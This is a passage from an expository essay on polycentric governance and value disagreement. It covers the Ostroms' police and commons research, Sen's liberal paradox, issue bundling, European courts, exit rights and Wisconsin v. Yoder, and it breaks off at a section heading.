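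The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the word "polycentric" into social theory in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). His main example was science. Scientists choose their own problems, join and leave research teams, and adjust their plans to what others have discovered. In a later essay, he compared them to people doing a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, everyone else can see which pieces might go next, so nobody has to direct the work.

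Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren took up a similar idea in 1961 to defend American metropolitan areas, where many towns and agencies provided services side by side. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge the local governments. The three replied that an area with many governments might be a working system or a mess, and that only studying it would show which.

Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, explains how a polycentric order differs from a state with separate branches of government. A legislature and a court do different jobs, so each has a monopoly on its job. In a polycentric order, several centres do the same job, so people can compare them and the centres can compete.

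A system with several decision-makers is fragmented, not polycentric, if they share no rules about who does what. Suppose two ambulance services cover the same street. They form a small polycentric system if they have agreed who answers which calls and each tries to match the other's response times. Without such an agreement, both might turn up for one heart attack and neither for the next.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, saw a system of this kind as a young researcher in California. Water companies, cities and oil companies were pumping so much groundwater from a coastal basin that seawater was seeping in. They met every month in a private association, argued in court about who was to blame, and then asked the legislature and the voters to create a special district to refill the basin. They needed several centres because a private association has no power to tax and a court can't hold monthly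 meetings.

### Big and small police departments

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested reformers' belief that large police departments work better. They matched neighbourhoods on housing density, income, age, race and home ownership, so that they differed mainly in the kind of department that served them. Then they surveyed residents about the police and estimated what each department spent there. For example, Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared one big-city department with two neighbourhood-sized ones serving Black residents.

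The team studied Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large central department did better overall than small departments in similar neighbourhoods. According to GEO, a publication about cooperative economics, the team also looked at a 1966 survey of 2,000 residents in 109 cities. Bigger cities spent more, but higher spending wasn't associated with better ratings from residents.

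A larger study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. It also found that the best size for a department depended on the task. Areas with many separate patrol forces tended to be more efficient, and so did areas with only a few crime laboratories and radio systems. A department that is the right size to patrol a suburb can therefore be far too small to run a laboratory.

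These are good studies for their time, but the researchers couldn't assign people to neighbourhoods at random. Residents who moved to a suburb because they liked how it was run would probably rate its police highly. More recently, *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing has generally been ineffective since it spread across the country, and attributes this to the way federal, state and local forces interact. That doesn't refute the earlier findings, since a local programme that depends on decisions made elsewhere isn't an independent centre.

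The studies show that small centres can be good at delivering a service. Their main limitation for understanding value conflict is that residents of matched neighbourhoods presumably wanted much the same things from the police, such as a quick response to a burglary. The studies therefore offer little evidence about who should decide when half the residents want the police to enforce a drug law and the other half want them to ignore it.

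### Eight principles for sharing a resource

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work is about *common-pool resources*, such as fisheries and irrigation canals. It is hard to keep people away from them, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Many economists thought users would ruin such a resource unless a government took it over or somebody owned it. Ostrom and her colleagues screened over 500 case studies and found many communities that had looked after such resources for generations.

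She first looked for the specific rules that made them succeed, but the rules varied too much from place to place. The team had recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she instead proposed eight broader principles that the lasting institutions shared.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 cases from them. A case supports a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or didn't meet it and failed. Three of the principles have two parts, which the review tested separately.

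| Principle | Supporting cases | Opposing cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
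| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 34 | 17 |

The last principle, *nested enterprises*, matters most for dividing authority. Small groups belong to larger ones, and each layer of organisation handles the problems that arise at its own scale. The layers share the work of allocating the resource, maintaining it, monitoring it, enforcing the rules and settling disputes. On a large irrigation system, for example, the farmers along one ditch might divide that ditch's water, delegates from all the ditches might divide the canal's, and a regional body might settle disputes between canals. The farmers can change the order of their turns without the region's permission,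 as long as they don't take more water than their ditch receives.

Cox and colleagues add that links can also connect groups at the same level. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts approved more than a century ago.

The evidence for nesting is the weakest of the eight. Of the 40 communities with nesting, 27 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 without it. If nesting had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 6.5% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for monitors who answer to users. Of the 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them.

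Even the stronger results are correlations, and the coders relied on the original author's account of each case. Cause and effect can also be hard to tell apart. One study of 95 Indian forest communities found that those with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition.

### Do the principles apply to values?

People who share a fishery all want fish left for next year. They may quarrel about shares, but they all see a bad catch as a signal that something has gone wrong. The three hospital boards have no such shared signal. If more of the sickest patients got beds and average waits grew longer, board 1 would see that as progress and board 3 as failure.

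Boundaries are also different, because a fence can keep a neighbour's goats off a pasture but can't stop the neighbour from caring about how people inside treat their children. Cox and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the principles hold for groups much larger than the villages in their data.

Some of the cases do involve values, though. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigators normally share water in proportion to the land each member owns, which also determines how much each must contribute to upkeep. In a drought, they instead make sure every member gets enough to survive. They have two ideas of fairness, contribution and need, and they use the level of the river to decide which applies. The hospital could similarly put need first in life-threatening emergencies and waiting time first otherwise.

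In Dhulikhel, Nepal, the municipality banned villagers from taking anything from a forest where custom had always allowed them to gather leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few people obeyed the ban, and the forest suffered. This suggests that a higher authority can make matters worse by overriding a local view of what is fair, even when both sides want to protect the forest.

So the principles about procedure seem to carry over best. People with different values can use accountable monitors, cheap ways to settle disputes and a say in changing the rules as much as fishers can. The political economist Ilia Murtazashvili has drawn up design principles for policing, which the early police studies didn't do, and applied them to American Indian reservations. But neither body of evidence shows that local control resolves conflicts about what is right.

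### Disagreement as a resource

Julian Müller thinks a polycentric order could help people learn from reasonable disagreement as well as keep such conflicts under control. In *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice* (2019), he criticizes political theorists for treating this disagreement as a nuisance or a threat. He regards modern democracies as a modus vivendi that leaves nobody satisfied even though everybody benefits, since most citizens would replace it with their own ideal if they could persuade the rest.

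His alternative is *polycentric democracy*, in which many largely independent political units compete under a framework that citizens control democratically. His case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about which institutions are best, partly because nobody has seen most of them at work.
2. In a single democracy, a minority has to convince the majority before it can try anything.
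3. If units can choose their own institutions, those who disagree can live under the rules they favour, which reduces conflict straight away.
4. Their results give everyone else evidence, and other units can copy what works.
5. So disagreement, which supplies the variety of experiments, ends up benefiting people who don't share the experimenters' views.

The argument is most convincing for disagreements about facts. If each hospital board ran its own hospital for five years, the network would learn how many patients died under each rule, and somebody who had supported board 3 because they expected few deaths might change their mind. But someone who thought queue-jumping was wrong whatever the death rate wouldn't have to change theirs. Müller can say that such people are at least free to live under their own rule, though this only helps them live with the disagreement, not learn from it.

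One reviewer of the book raised two further problems. First, some doctrines are meant for a whole society. A utilitarian, or a Catholic who wants the state to follow Church teaching, may prefer the present compromise, with its chance of converting everybody, to a system that encourages each unit to go its own way. Second, competition works best when people are willing to move, but most are attached to their families, friends and landscapes. The second problem seems less serious, because a town can copy its neighbour's successful school without anyone moving. The first is harder for Müller, because he wants a framework that people with very different doctrines could all accept.

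### Freedom or good experiments?

Two reasons for wanting many centres are also in tension. The moral reason is that people should be free to live with others who share their values. The epistemic reason is that a society with many centres can learn more about which arrangements work. Manor argues that these reasons call for different divisions of authority.

The moral reason favours what Manor calls *laissez-faire polycentricity*, in which people may found, join and leave communities as they like. The epistemic reason mostly favours *planned polycentricity*, which restricts these freedoms, because an experiment without controls doesn't show what caused the result.

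Suppose two towns each have 100 pupils, 60 of whom would pass their exams under any rules. North Town adopts a strict new homework policy that has no effect. Twenty able pupils from South Town move there because their parents like the policy. North Town now has 80 passes out of 120, or 67%, and South Town has 40 out of 80, or 50%, so the policy looks very successful. The region could avoid this mistake by choosing the trial town at random and making families wait two years before transferring, but then some parents couldn't send their children to the school they believed in.

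Planning also helps a society decide which arrangements to test. Manor says that if a society is fairly confident one arrangement is better than another, it should put more effort into exploring the better one, whereas people left to themselves might mostly choose the other. The case for planning is weaker when nobody has thought of most of the possibilities, because free communities are more likely to invent something new. In another essay, Manor adds that living under different institutions teaches people to see things differently, which is a reason to let communities diverge.

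A legislature must know what it wants from decentralization. If it lets regions set their own speed limits to learn which limit saves the most lives, it should require them all to count accidents in the same way. But it should not move families between communities to get better data on school prayer when it has left that decision to communities out of respect for their consciences.

### Sen's liberal paradox

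Respect for local choice can also conflict with what everybody wants. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 for individuals and their private lives, and the proof applies equally to groups. In a hypothetical example, a distributor can send its only copy of a controversial film to the village of Northam, to the village of Southam or to neither.

| Village | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northam | Neither | Northam | Southam |
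| Southam | Northam | Southam | Neither |

Northam disapproves of the film and wants nobody to see it. But it thinks Southam is easily corrupted, so it would rather watch the film than let Southam watch it. Southam likes the film and thinks seeing it would do Northam good.

Sen required the collective ranking to have no cycles and to meet Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain and weak Pareto. He added a condition he called *minimal liberalism*, that at least two parties must each have the final say between some pair of options. Here, each village has the final say on whether the film comes to its own hall or goes nowhere.

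1. Northam would rather the film went nowhere than came to Northam. So the ranking puts Neither above Northam.
2. Southam would rather have the film than let it go nowhere. So the ranking puts Southam above Neither.
3. Both villages would rather it went to Northam than to Southam. So, by weak Pareto, the ranking puts Northam above Southam.
4. Northam is now above Southam, Southam above Neither, and Neither above Northam. This is a cycle, so no ranking meets the conditions.

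If the two parties' pairs had no option in common, applying unanimity once more would produce the same kind of cycle. The proof doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Arrow's theorem does, so dropping that condition doesn't avoid the problem.

If each village exercises its right, Northam refuses the film and Southam shows it. Yet both would have preferred Northam to show it instead. The conflict arises because each cares about what the other watches. If they cared only about their own halls, there would be no other outcome that both preferred. But values are often about other people's conduct, since anyone who thinks a practice is cruel will usually object to it in the next village too.

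Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. Northam has a right to turn the film away. But if it does, Southam will use its own right to take the film, which is the result Northam likes least. So Northam has a good reason to waive its right and show the film, which both villages prefer to Southam taking it.

This works if Northam is willing and can be trusted. But once Southam has given up its claim, Northam would still like to cancel the screening. Sen pointed out that enforcing bargains about private conduct can require a good deal of intrusion, and somebody might have to check that the people of Northam were really watching. Northam might also refuse on principle, because it doesn't want to do something it thinks wrong just to stop its neighbours from doing it. And when the right belongs to a group, its council would be waiving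 it for residents who never agreed. (The next section takes up their position.)

Robert Nozick, also in 1974, denied that rights rank options. He held that a right lets its holder settle some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. Northam's refusal rules out a screening in Northam, and Southam's acceptance rules out the option of having no screening. Only a screening in Southam remains, so there is no cycle. Peter Gärdenfors made this idea precise in 1981 by treating rights as part of a *game form*, which specifies what each party may do and what happens for every combination of choices.

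The game form removes the contradiction, but the villages can still end up with a result they both like less than another. Whether they do can depend on details that have little to do with anyone's rights. Suppose the distributor asks one village first and offers the film to the other only if the first says no:

- If Northam is asked first, it knows that Southam will take the film if it refuses. It prefers showing the film to that, so it accepts.
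- If Southam is asked first, it knows that Northam will refuse the film if it gets the chance. It would rather have the film than see it go nowhere, so it accepts.

Both villages have the right to refuse, but the distributor decides where the film is shown by choosing which one to ring first.

### Who draws the lines?

How issues are grouped can matter as much as the order in which people decide them. Marengo and Settepanella (2014), in *Social choice among complex objects*, study votes on bundles of connected issues. Their example is a group of friends planning an evening. "The cinema" is a package of a film, a time and a way of getting there, and whoever puts the packages together has a lot of influence over what the group chooses.

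The same thing can happen with values. In another constructed example, three equally large groups in a town are considering whether to fund faith schools and whether to let shops open on Sundays. The town currently does neither.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | Schools only | Both | Neither | Sundays only |
| Shopkeepers | Sundays only | Both | Neither | Schools only |
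| Trade unionists | Neither | Schools only | Sundays only | Both |

The believers, shopkeepers and unionists can get different results without changing their values, depending on who decides what. If a school board and a trade board each hold a majority vote on their own proposal, both proposals fail by two groups to one. If a single council must accept or reject the proposals together, believers and shopkeepers outvote the unionists and both pass. If the council can consider any combination, majority preferences form a cycle in which "both" beats "neither", "schools only" beats "both", and "neither" beats "schools only".

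Marengo and Settepanella prove how far this power extends. They call a result locally stable if no change within a single bundle would win a vote. Someone who controls the bundles can make a result locally stable exactly when every option that would beat it differs from it on more than one issue. In the town, only "both" beats "neither", and it differs from it on two issues, so separating the issues protects the status quo. But "schools only" beats "both" and differs from it on just one issue, so no bundling can protect "both" without a rule against amendments.

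They also find that large bundles tend to produce cycles, while small ones tend to avoid them but leave more results locally stable, so the outcome depends more on where the process starts and which issue comes up first. Their model assumes that people vote sincerely, but real groups might respond by voting tactically. Even so, dividing authority between a school board and a trade board is clearly more than an administrative choice, because it can affect what gets decided.

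Boundaries between people have a similar effect. The residents of Crook County, the climbers of the United States and the tribes with ties to Devils Tower could each plausibly decide whether to allow climbing there in June, and they could well reach three different decisions. Choosing which group decides largely settles the dispute, so a government can't present that choice as a neutral first step.

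### Choosing a level

The usual rule of thumb is *subsidiarity*, which says that a question should go to the lowest level that can deal with it adequately. It comes from Catholic social teaching, and the European Union's treaties use a version of it. Outside the areas reserved to it, the Union is supposed to act only when its member states can't achieve a goal well enough by themselves and the Union could do better. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a decision upwards. The rule's weakness is that groups with different values disagree about what an adequate result would be.

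The political theorist Peter Levine attributes a more specific idea to Elinor Ostrom, that citizens generally benefit when the scale of an organisation matches the scale of the problem. Together with the results above, it suggests some questions to ask before giving a decision to anyone:

1. *Whom does it affect?* The deciding body should include nearly everyone who bears the consequences. Disapproval alone shouldn't normally count as a consequence, or Northam could decide what Southam watches. But outsiders who object because somebody inside is being harmed have a much better claim to be heard.
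2. *Would different local answers get in each other's way?* Two towns can keep different library hours but can't drive on different sides of a shared road. The hospital's boards can each keep the cases that raise two considerations, but cases like that of P, Q and R need a single body, which the network should choose before such a case arrives.
3. *Can different levels take different parts?* Small police departments did well at patrolling and badly at running laboratories. At Devils Tower, the tribes could choose the dates of the closure while the Park Service remained responsible for safety.
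4. *Could anyone learn from variety?* If the dispute is partly about facts, several centres should try different rules and record the results in the same way. This is a poor reason to experiment when a mistake would do permanent harm.
5. *Who gains from this way of dividing things up?* People should settle boundaries and bundles before they know whom these will favour in a particular dispute. Those who lose should be able to appeal to somebody other than the people who drew the lines.

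The first question can be the hardest to answer impartially. Opponents of abortion count the fetus among those affected and many defenders don't, so their disagreement about who should decide is largely a disagreement about abortion itself.

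## What happens at the borders, and to dissenters inside a group?

Some cases will involve two centres at once, however carefully a society divides up its decisions. A couple might marry in one country and separate in another, or a factory in one region might pollute the next. Courts have dealt with such cases for centuries, and their methods show how legal systems with different values can work together without merging. These methods do much less to help people who disagree with their own group.

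### Using another country's law

Courts use *choice-of-law rules* to decide which country's law to apply. For example, to judge whether a wedding was properly conducted, a court usually applies the law of the place where it happened. A judge can apply a foreign law without thinking it is better than her own country's.

These rules resemble the bridge rules between the hospital and the clinic and can produce the same kind of loop. One country's rules might send a case to a second country's law, while the second country's rules send it back. The European Union's rules on accidents avoid this by sending the judge only to the other country's ordinary law, not to its choice-of-law rules.

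Courts also enforce many foreign judgments without hearing the case again. Most can refuse under a *public-policy exception* if enforcement would violate a fundamental principle of their own law. In 1995 a Paris court convicted a German doctor, Dieter Krombach, over the death of his stepdaughter and ordered him to pay damages to her father. The court refused to hear Krombach's lawyers because he hadn't appeared in person. In 2000 the European Court of Justice ruled that German courts could decline to enforce the award because his lawyers hadn't been heard. They couldn't have declined just because they would have awarded less, since courts that used the exception whenever they disagreed with a result would hardly be enforcing foreign judgments.

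### A schoolbook in Strasbourg

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, someone who has lost in the national courts can complain to a common court in Strasbourg, the European Court of Human Rights. The court leaves each member state some room to decide for itself, which the judges call the *margin of appreciation*. The *Handyside case* (1976) is the classic example.

Richard Handyside, a London publisher, had bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with 26 pages about sex. It also appeared in about a dozen other European countries. In 1971 the police seized around 1,200 copies, though they missed most of the print run. A magistrate fined Handyside £50 under the obscenity laws and ordered the destruction of the seized books. After losing his appeal in England, he complained to Strasbourg, where the judges went through four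 questions:

1. *Had the state interfered with his freedom of expression?* It had, and the British government didn't deny it.
2. *Did the law provide for this?* It did, and Handyside accepted that the English courts had applied it correctly.
3. *Did the law have a permitted aim?* It did, because the Convention allows restrictions that protect morals.
4. *Was the interference "necessary in a democratic society"?* The judges found no uniform European conception of morals and thought national authorities were better placed to judge what morals required. They therefore asked whether the English courts had relevant and sufficient reasons. The book was for children aged 12 and over, and the judges accepted that some passages might encourage them to do things that were harmful or even criminal. Handyside lost.

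So states could still set their own standards of sexual morality and make the first judgment about whether the book was a danger. But in every state, a restriction had to have a basis in law, serve a permitted aim and be proportionate to that aim, and the Strasbourg judges had the final say on whether it met these conditions. They also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

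The floor limits how much a state may restrict speech, but the Convention never requires a state to restrict it. It therefore made no difference that a Glasgow magistrate had acquitted a bookseller charged over the Schoolbook, or that nobody had prosecuted anyone in Northern Ireland.

The margin is narrower for some rights, and the Convention's ban on torture has no exceptions. The margin can also shrink as opinion changes. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the same court ruled against Northern Ireland's law criminalising sex between men, although the government again appealed to local morals. The judges noted that most member states no longer had such laws, and that this one affected a very intimate part of people's lives.

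One criticism is that a gay man's rights in Belfast shouldn't depend on what legislators in other countries think. Another is that "local morals" usually means the morals of whoever governs. Foster, in *Fifty years after Handyside*, writes that the prosecution revealed much about the public morals of the British establishment. The Glasgow acquittal suggests that even British courts disagreed about the book. According to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*, the uncensored version wasn't published in the UK until 2014.

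### Two courts that both claim the last word

The members of the Convention at least agree on which court decides last, but in the European Union this is disputed. The Court of Justice holds that EU law overrides national law, including constitutions, while Germany's Constitutional Court holds that EU law applies in Germany only as far as the German constitution permits.

The two courts nearly clashed in 1974, over a deposit that a company had lost for not exporting all the maize its licence covered. The German judges said they would check European law against German basic rights *so long as* (in German, *solange*) Europe had no comparable catalogue of rights. Over the next few years the Court of Justice developed its own protection of basic rights. In 1986 the German judges said they would stop checking, so long as this protection remained generally equivalent to Germany's. Lawyers call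 the two decisions *Solange I* and *Solange II*.

Neither court gave up its claim to final authority. *Constitutional pluralism* is the theory that they never need to, because courts can leave the question open and manage their conflicts through dialogue and restraint.

Kelemen and Pech, in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism*, argue that this worked only while national courts cooperated in good faith. Hungary's government from 2010 and Poland's from 2015 weakened the independence of their courts, then borrowed the pluralists' language to resist EU law. Hungary claimed that control over migration was part of its "constitutional identity". Poland's government cited pluralist scholars to defend its changes to the judiciary. Kelemen and Pech compare this to "nullification", the doctrine that American states may disregard federal laws they consider unconstitutional. Segregationists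 revived that doctrine to resist school integration. Kelemen and Pech argue that if a respected German court can refuse to follow EU law in the name of national identity, a court controlled by its government can do the same. They favor returning to the simple primacy of EU law.

Defenders reply that people can abuse any idea, and that pluralism has always required sincere cooperation, which captured courts don't offer. Some also think people can recognize abuse by looking at what a claim protects, how it arose and how a court presses it.

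Pluralism made defiance look respectable and gave nobody the authority to decide which courts were still acting in good faith. But it seems unlikely to have caused the attacks on the courts, since a government willing to replace its judges would probably also ignore a doctrine of primacy.

Armin von Bogdandy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2012 called "reverse *Solange*". The EU would let each country handle basic rights within its borders as long as it protected the essence of those rights. If violations became systemic, people could rely on EU law against their own government. Countries could still disagree about migration or marriage, but they would all commit to keeping their courts independent, because they use those courts to handle their disagreements.

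### Is freedom to leave enough?

Choice-of-law rules and margins of appreciation mostly treat a country as one party with one set of values. But every group has members who disagree with it, and leaving the group alone may leave those members under its leaders' control. Philosophers call this the problem of *minorities within minorities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among those at risk, and notes that leaders may exaggerate how united their group is.

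The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, thinks the right to leave is protection enough. He pictures a free society as a sea with many islands, each with its own rules, and people who can move between them. His argument, which the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* explains using a group that keeps women at home, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody should force people to act against their conscience.
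2. If the state makes a group give up a practice, it forces members who believe in the practice to act against their conscience.
3. A group doesn't force a dissenter to do anything if she is free to leave.
4. So the state should let groups live by their own rules, provided that members can leave.

Norton (2021) points out in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that this makes freedom of association valuable even for people who aren't interested in freedom.

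Kukathas doesn't want the state to give groups special rights, partly because such rights strengthen the groups' leaders. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, he mentions Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia who disputed some politically sensitive claims about their culture and found that the Aboriginal political elite and its institutions opposed them. He would let outsiders criticize a group, withdraw their resources or offer sanctuary to people who leave, but not take the group over.

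But he accepts harsh consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as tolerating communities that leave children illiterate, enforce arranged marriages, deny their members conventional medical care and inflict cruel punishments.

Susan Moller Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, replied that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and are raised to believe that a woman's proper place is under someone else's authority. A reply to an earlier Boston Review essay of hers likewise calls exit crucial but not sufficient for girls.

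The same legal right to leave a group can protect its members unequally. Suppose a brother and sister belong to a strict community, and each values life outside at 70. Leaving would subtract 20 from that for the brother, because he has a trade and some friends in town. It would subtract 45 for his sister, because she left school early and might lose her children. He will leave if life inside becomes worth less than 50 to him, but she will stay until it is worth less than 25. Leaders who want to keep them both can therefore treat her much worse. Her complaints will probably also carry less weight than his, since everyone knows she is unlikely to leave.

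Kukathas answers that the hardship of leaving affects whether someone decides to leave, but not whether she is free to. This is right in one sense, because leaving a marriage or a church can be very painful even when nobody has done anything wrong. But leaving is hard for the sister partly because the community took her out of school. Baccarini and Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that Kukathas fails to protect freedom of conscience, the value he starts from. The third step of his argument looks weak if a group can bring up children so that they can't manage anywhere else.

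Outsiders can also be too quick to see oppression. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. A state that banned the headscarf to liberate them would override their decision.

### The Amish children

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is a good test of these positions. The Amish are a Christian community who live mostly by farming and avoid much modern technology. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers in Wisconsin kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16. A court fined each father $5. The fathers argued that high school would teach their children competitive and worldly values and might eventually destroy their community.

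The Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. The justices accepted that the Amish trained their children well for farm life, and that one or two more years of school would add little. Wisconsin had worried about children who later left the community, but the Court found no evidence that they became a burden on society.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had treated the case as a dispute between parents and the state. Only one of the children had testified about her own religious views. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that the decision could permanently prevent it.

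On Kukathas's view, the parents should clearly win, even if their children had never been to school. Okin's argument counts against the parents, since more schooling would make it easier for the children to leave the group. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, raises the more troubling possibility that some groups take children out of school so that they won't be tempted to leave.

Most Amish children eventually join the church, but this is weak evidence for either side. They might stay because they like the life or because they feel unprepared for any other. *Yoder* is also a fairly mild case, because the children had enough schooling to read, write and do arithmetic. The argument for intervening would be much stronger if a group stopped teaching its children at age eight.

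### What each remedy asks groups to share

The proposed remedies give dissenters different kinds of help, and each requires groups to share something more than the right to leave.

| Remedy | What it gives a dissenter | What every group must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exit alone | Somewhere else to live | Nobody may hold members by force |
| Guaranteed education | Skills for life outside | A common minimum of schooling, with inspections |
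| Minimum rights | Protection without leaving | A list of rights and a body to enforce it |
| Shared jurisdiction | A second authority to turn to | A division of powers and a rule for switching |

Even a right to exit alone requires someone to stop groups from preventing their members from leaving. In the Big Think interview *Plato and Hobbes*, Kukathas contrasts his archipelago with the Soviet labour camps, which nobody was free to leave. People who leave may also need money. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court refused a share of a Hutterite colony's property to members expelled after changing their religion.

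Guaranteed education helps children before they have to choose, and it lets adults live as they like. But schooling isn't neutral about values, as the Amish parents saw, so this remedy can't fully satisfy a group that wants its children to know only one way of life.

Minimum rights protect people who want to stay in their group. Will Kymlicka (2019) argues that if relations between groups are more or less just, ignoring human rights leaves the weak unprotected from the powerful in their own community. He supports *external protections*, which shield a group from the wider society, but not *internal restrictions*, by which a group limits its own members' basic liberties. Kukathas objects that Kymlicka would enforce this distinction only against very serious abuses, such as slavery, so in practice groups keep most of their power over members.

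Jeff Spinner-Halev argues that a state that has oppressed a group is poorly suited to reform it, so he would normally leave such groups some autonomy except in cases of serious physical harm. This is a strong reason to let a tribe revise its own rules, but it doesn't help a woman whom they disadvantage in the meantime. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court refused to overturn a tribal rule that excluded the children of women who married outsiders but admitted the children of men who did.

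Most of these proposals come down to intervening or relying on exit, a choice that *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) examines. Ayelet Shachar looked for a third option in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists under her name for it, "transformative accommodation". It has three main parts:

1. Each area of law divides into smaller matters. In a divorce, for example, a religious court might decide whether the marriage is over in the eyes of the faith, while a state court divides the property.
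2. Neither authority controls all the matters in a dispute.
3. If one authority fails to give a member a remedy by an agreed point, the member can take the matter to the other.

Both authorities then have a reason to treat people well, because otherwise they lose cases. But the matters they decide affect each other. For example, a husband can refuse a religious divorce until his wife gives up her share of the house. New York partly deals with this by letting judges consider such a refusal when they divide the property. Like the right to leave, the right to switch may also fail if a woman's relatives would never forgive her for using it.

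These remedies work best together. Children's need for education and basic physical protection should probably override a group's authority, since children never chose to join and can't leave. We have more reason to rely on exit and shared jurisdiction for adults, provided someone checks whether members use them.

### Smoke and cheap labour

Groups sometimes harm outsiders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The smelter stayed open, but it had to control its emissions, and Canada had to pay damages.

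The conditions about seriousness and evidence stop neighbours from treating everything they dislike as a harm. It also matters whether people can protect themselves on their own side of the border. English officials could seize the Schoolbook in London without asking Denmark to ban it, but farmers in Washington couldn't keep out the smoke. A common authority has the best claim to overrule a local one when the harm is serious, well proven and hard to keep out.

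Competition can stop a group from acting on its values even when nothing harmful crosses the border. Suppose two states with cotton mills both want to ban child labour. Each values its own ban at 5, but a state that bans it alone loses business worth 7 to the other.

| Choice | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Both ban it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first bans it | −2 | 7 |
| Only the second bans it | 7 | −2 |
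| Neither bans it | 0 | 0 |

Each state gains 2 by allowing child labour, whatever the other does. Both therefore allow it and end up with 0, although both would prefer the 5 they could get from a common ban. In 1916, partly because of this kind of competition, the US Congress used its power over interstate trade to pass a law against child labour. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918, ruling that the matter belonged to the states, but abandoned that position in 1941.

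Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel described how California's strict car emissions rules spread because manufacturers wanted to sell cars there. A government considering a common minimum should therefore ask whether each centre would keep its lower standard if all the others raised theirs. If a centre would raise its standard too, the minimum helps it do what it already wanted. If it would keep the lower standard because its people really think 14-year-olds should work, the minimum overrides their values and needs a different justification, such as the children's interests.

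### When a system is coming apart

American courts before the Civil War show how these links can fail. For almost thirty years, Missouri's courts freed many enslaved people whose owners had taken them to live on free soil. In 1852, as the conflict over slavery worsened, the state's supreme court refused to free Dred Scott and gave as one reason that "times now are not as they were". Meanwhile, a federal law of 1850 required people in free states to help return people who had escaped slavery, and several northern states passed laws to obstruct it. Paul Finkelman's *An Imperfect Union* (1981) traces this breakdown.

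Disagreement alone isn't a sign of breakdown. The German judges in *Solange I* challenged European law openly, but they explained what would satisfy them and later kept their word. More worrying signs include the following:

- Courts start to refuse whole classes of each other's decisions, where they used to give reasons case by case.
- A government replaces the judges or officials who apply the common rules.
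- One centre punishes people for what they lawfully did in another, or makes the other's officials help enforce a rule they consider deeply wrong.
- Groups make it harder for their members to leave.

A system can also look stable because it ignores the people who suffer most. Courts in slave and free states cooperated better in the 1820s than in the 1850s, but that did little to help most enslaved people, who had no say in the arrangement. Ending such cooperation can be dangerous and still be better than continuing it.

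A recent dispute over abortion shows some of the same signs on a smaller scale. In 2025 a county clerk in New York refused to file a Texas judgment against a New York doctor accused of prescribing abortion pills to a woman in Texas. American states must normally honour each other's civil judgments, even those that conflict with their own public policy, but New York has passed laws to shield such doctors. Each state thinks the other is interfering in its territory. Their courts still routinely enforce each other's judgments about debts and divorces, so this looks more like a serious strain over one question than the break-up of a legal system. A refusal by New York's clerks to file Texas judgments about unpaid loans would be much more alarming.

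## How can one decision serve groups that still disagree?

Texas and New York can each keep their own abortion law, even while their courts disagree over it. Some choices can't be divided like this. A hospital network has one charter, a website either shows a warning under a post or doesn't, and a bed holds one patient. No rule for combining everyone's rankings can always meet all of Arrow's conditions, but a procedure can guarantee something less ambitious, such as a fair share of the result or protection from a result that only one side likes.

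### A share of the list

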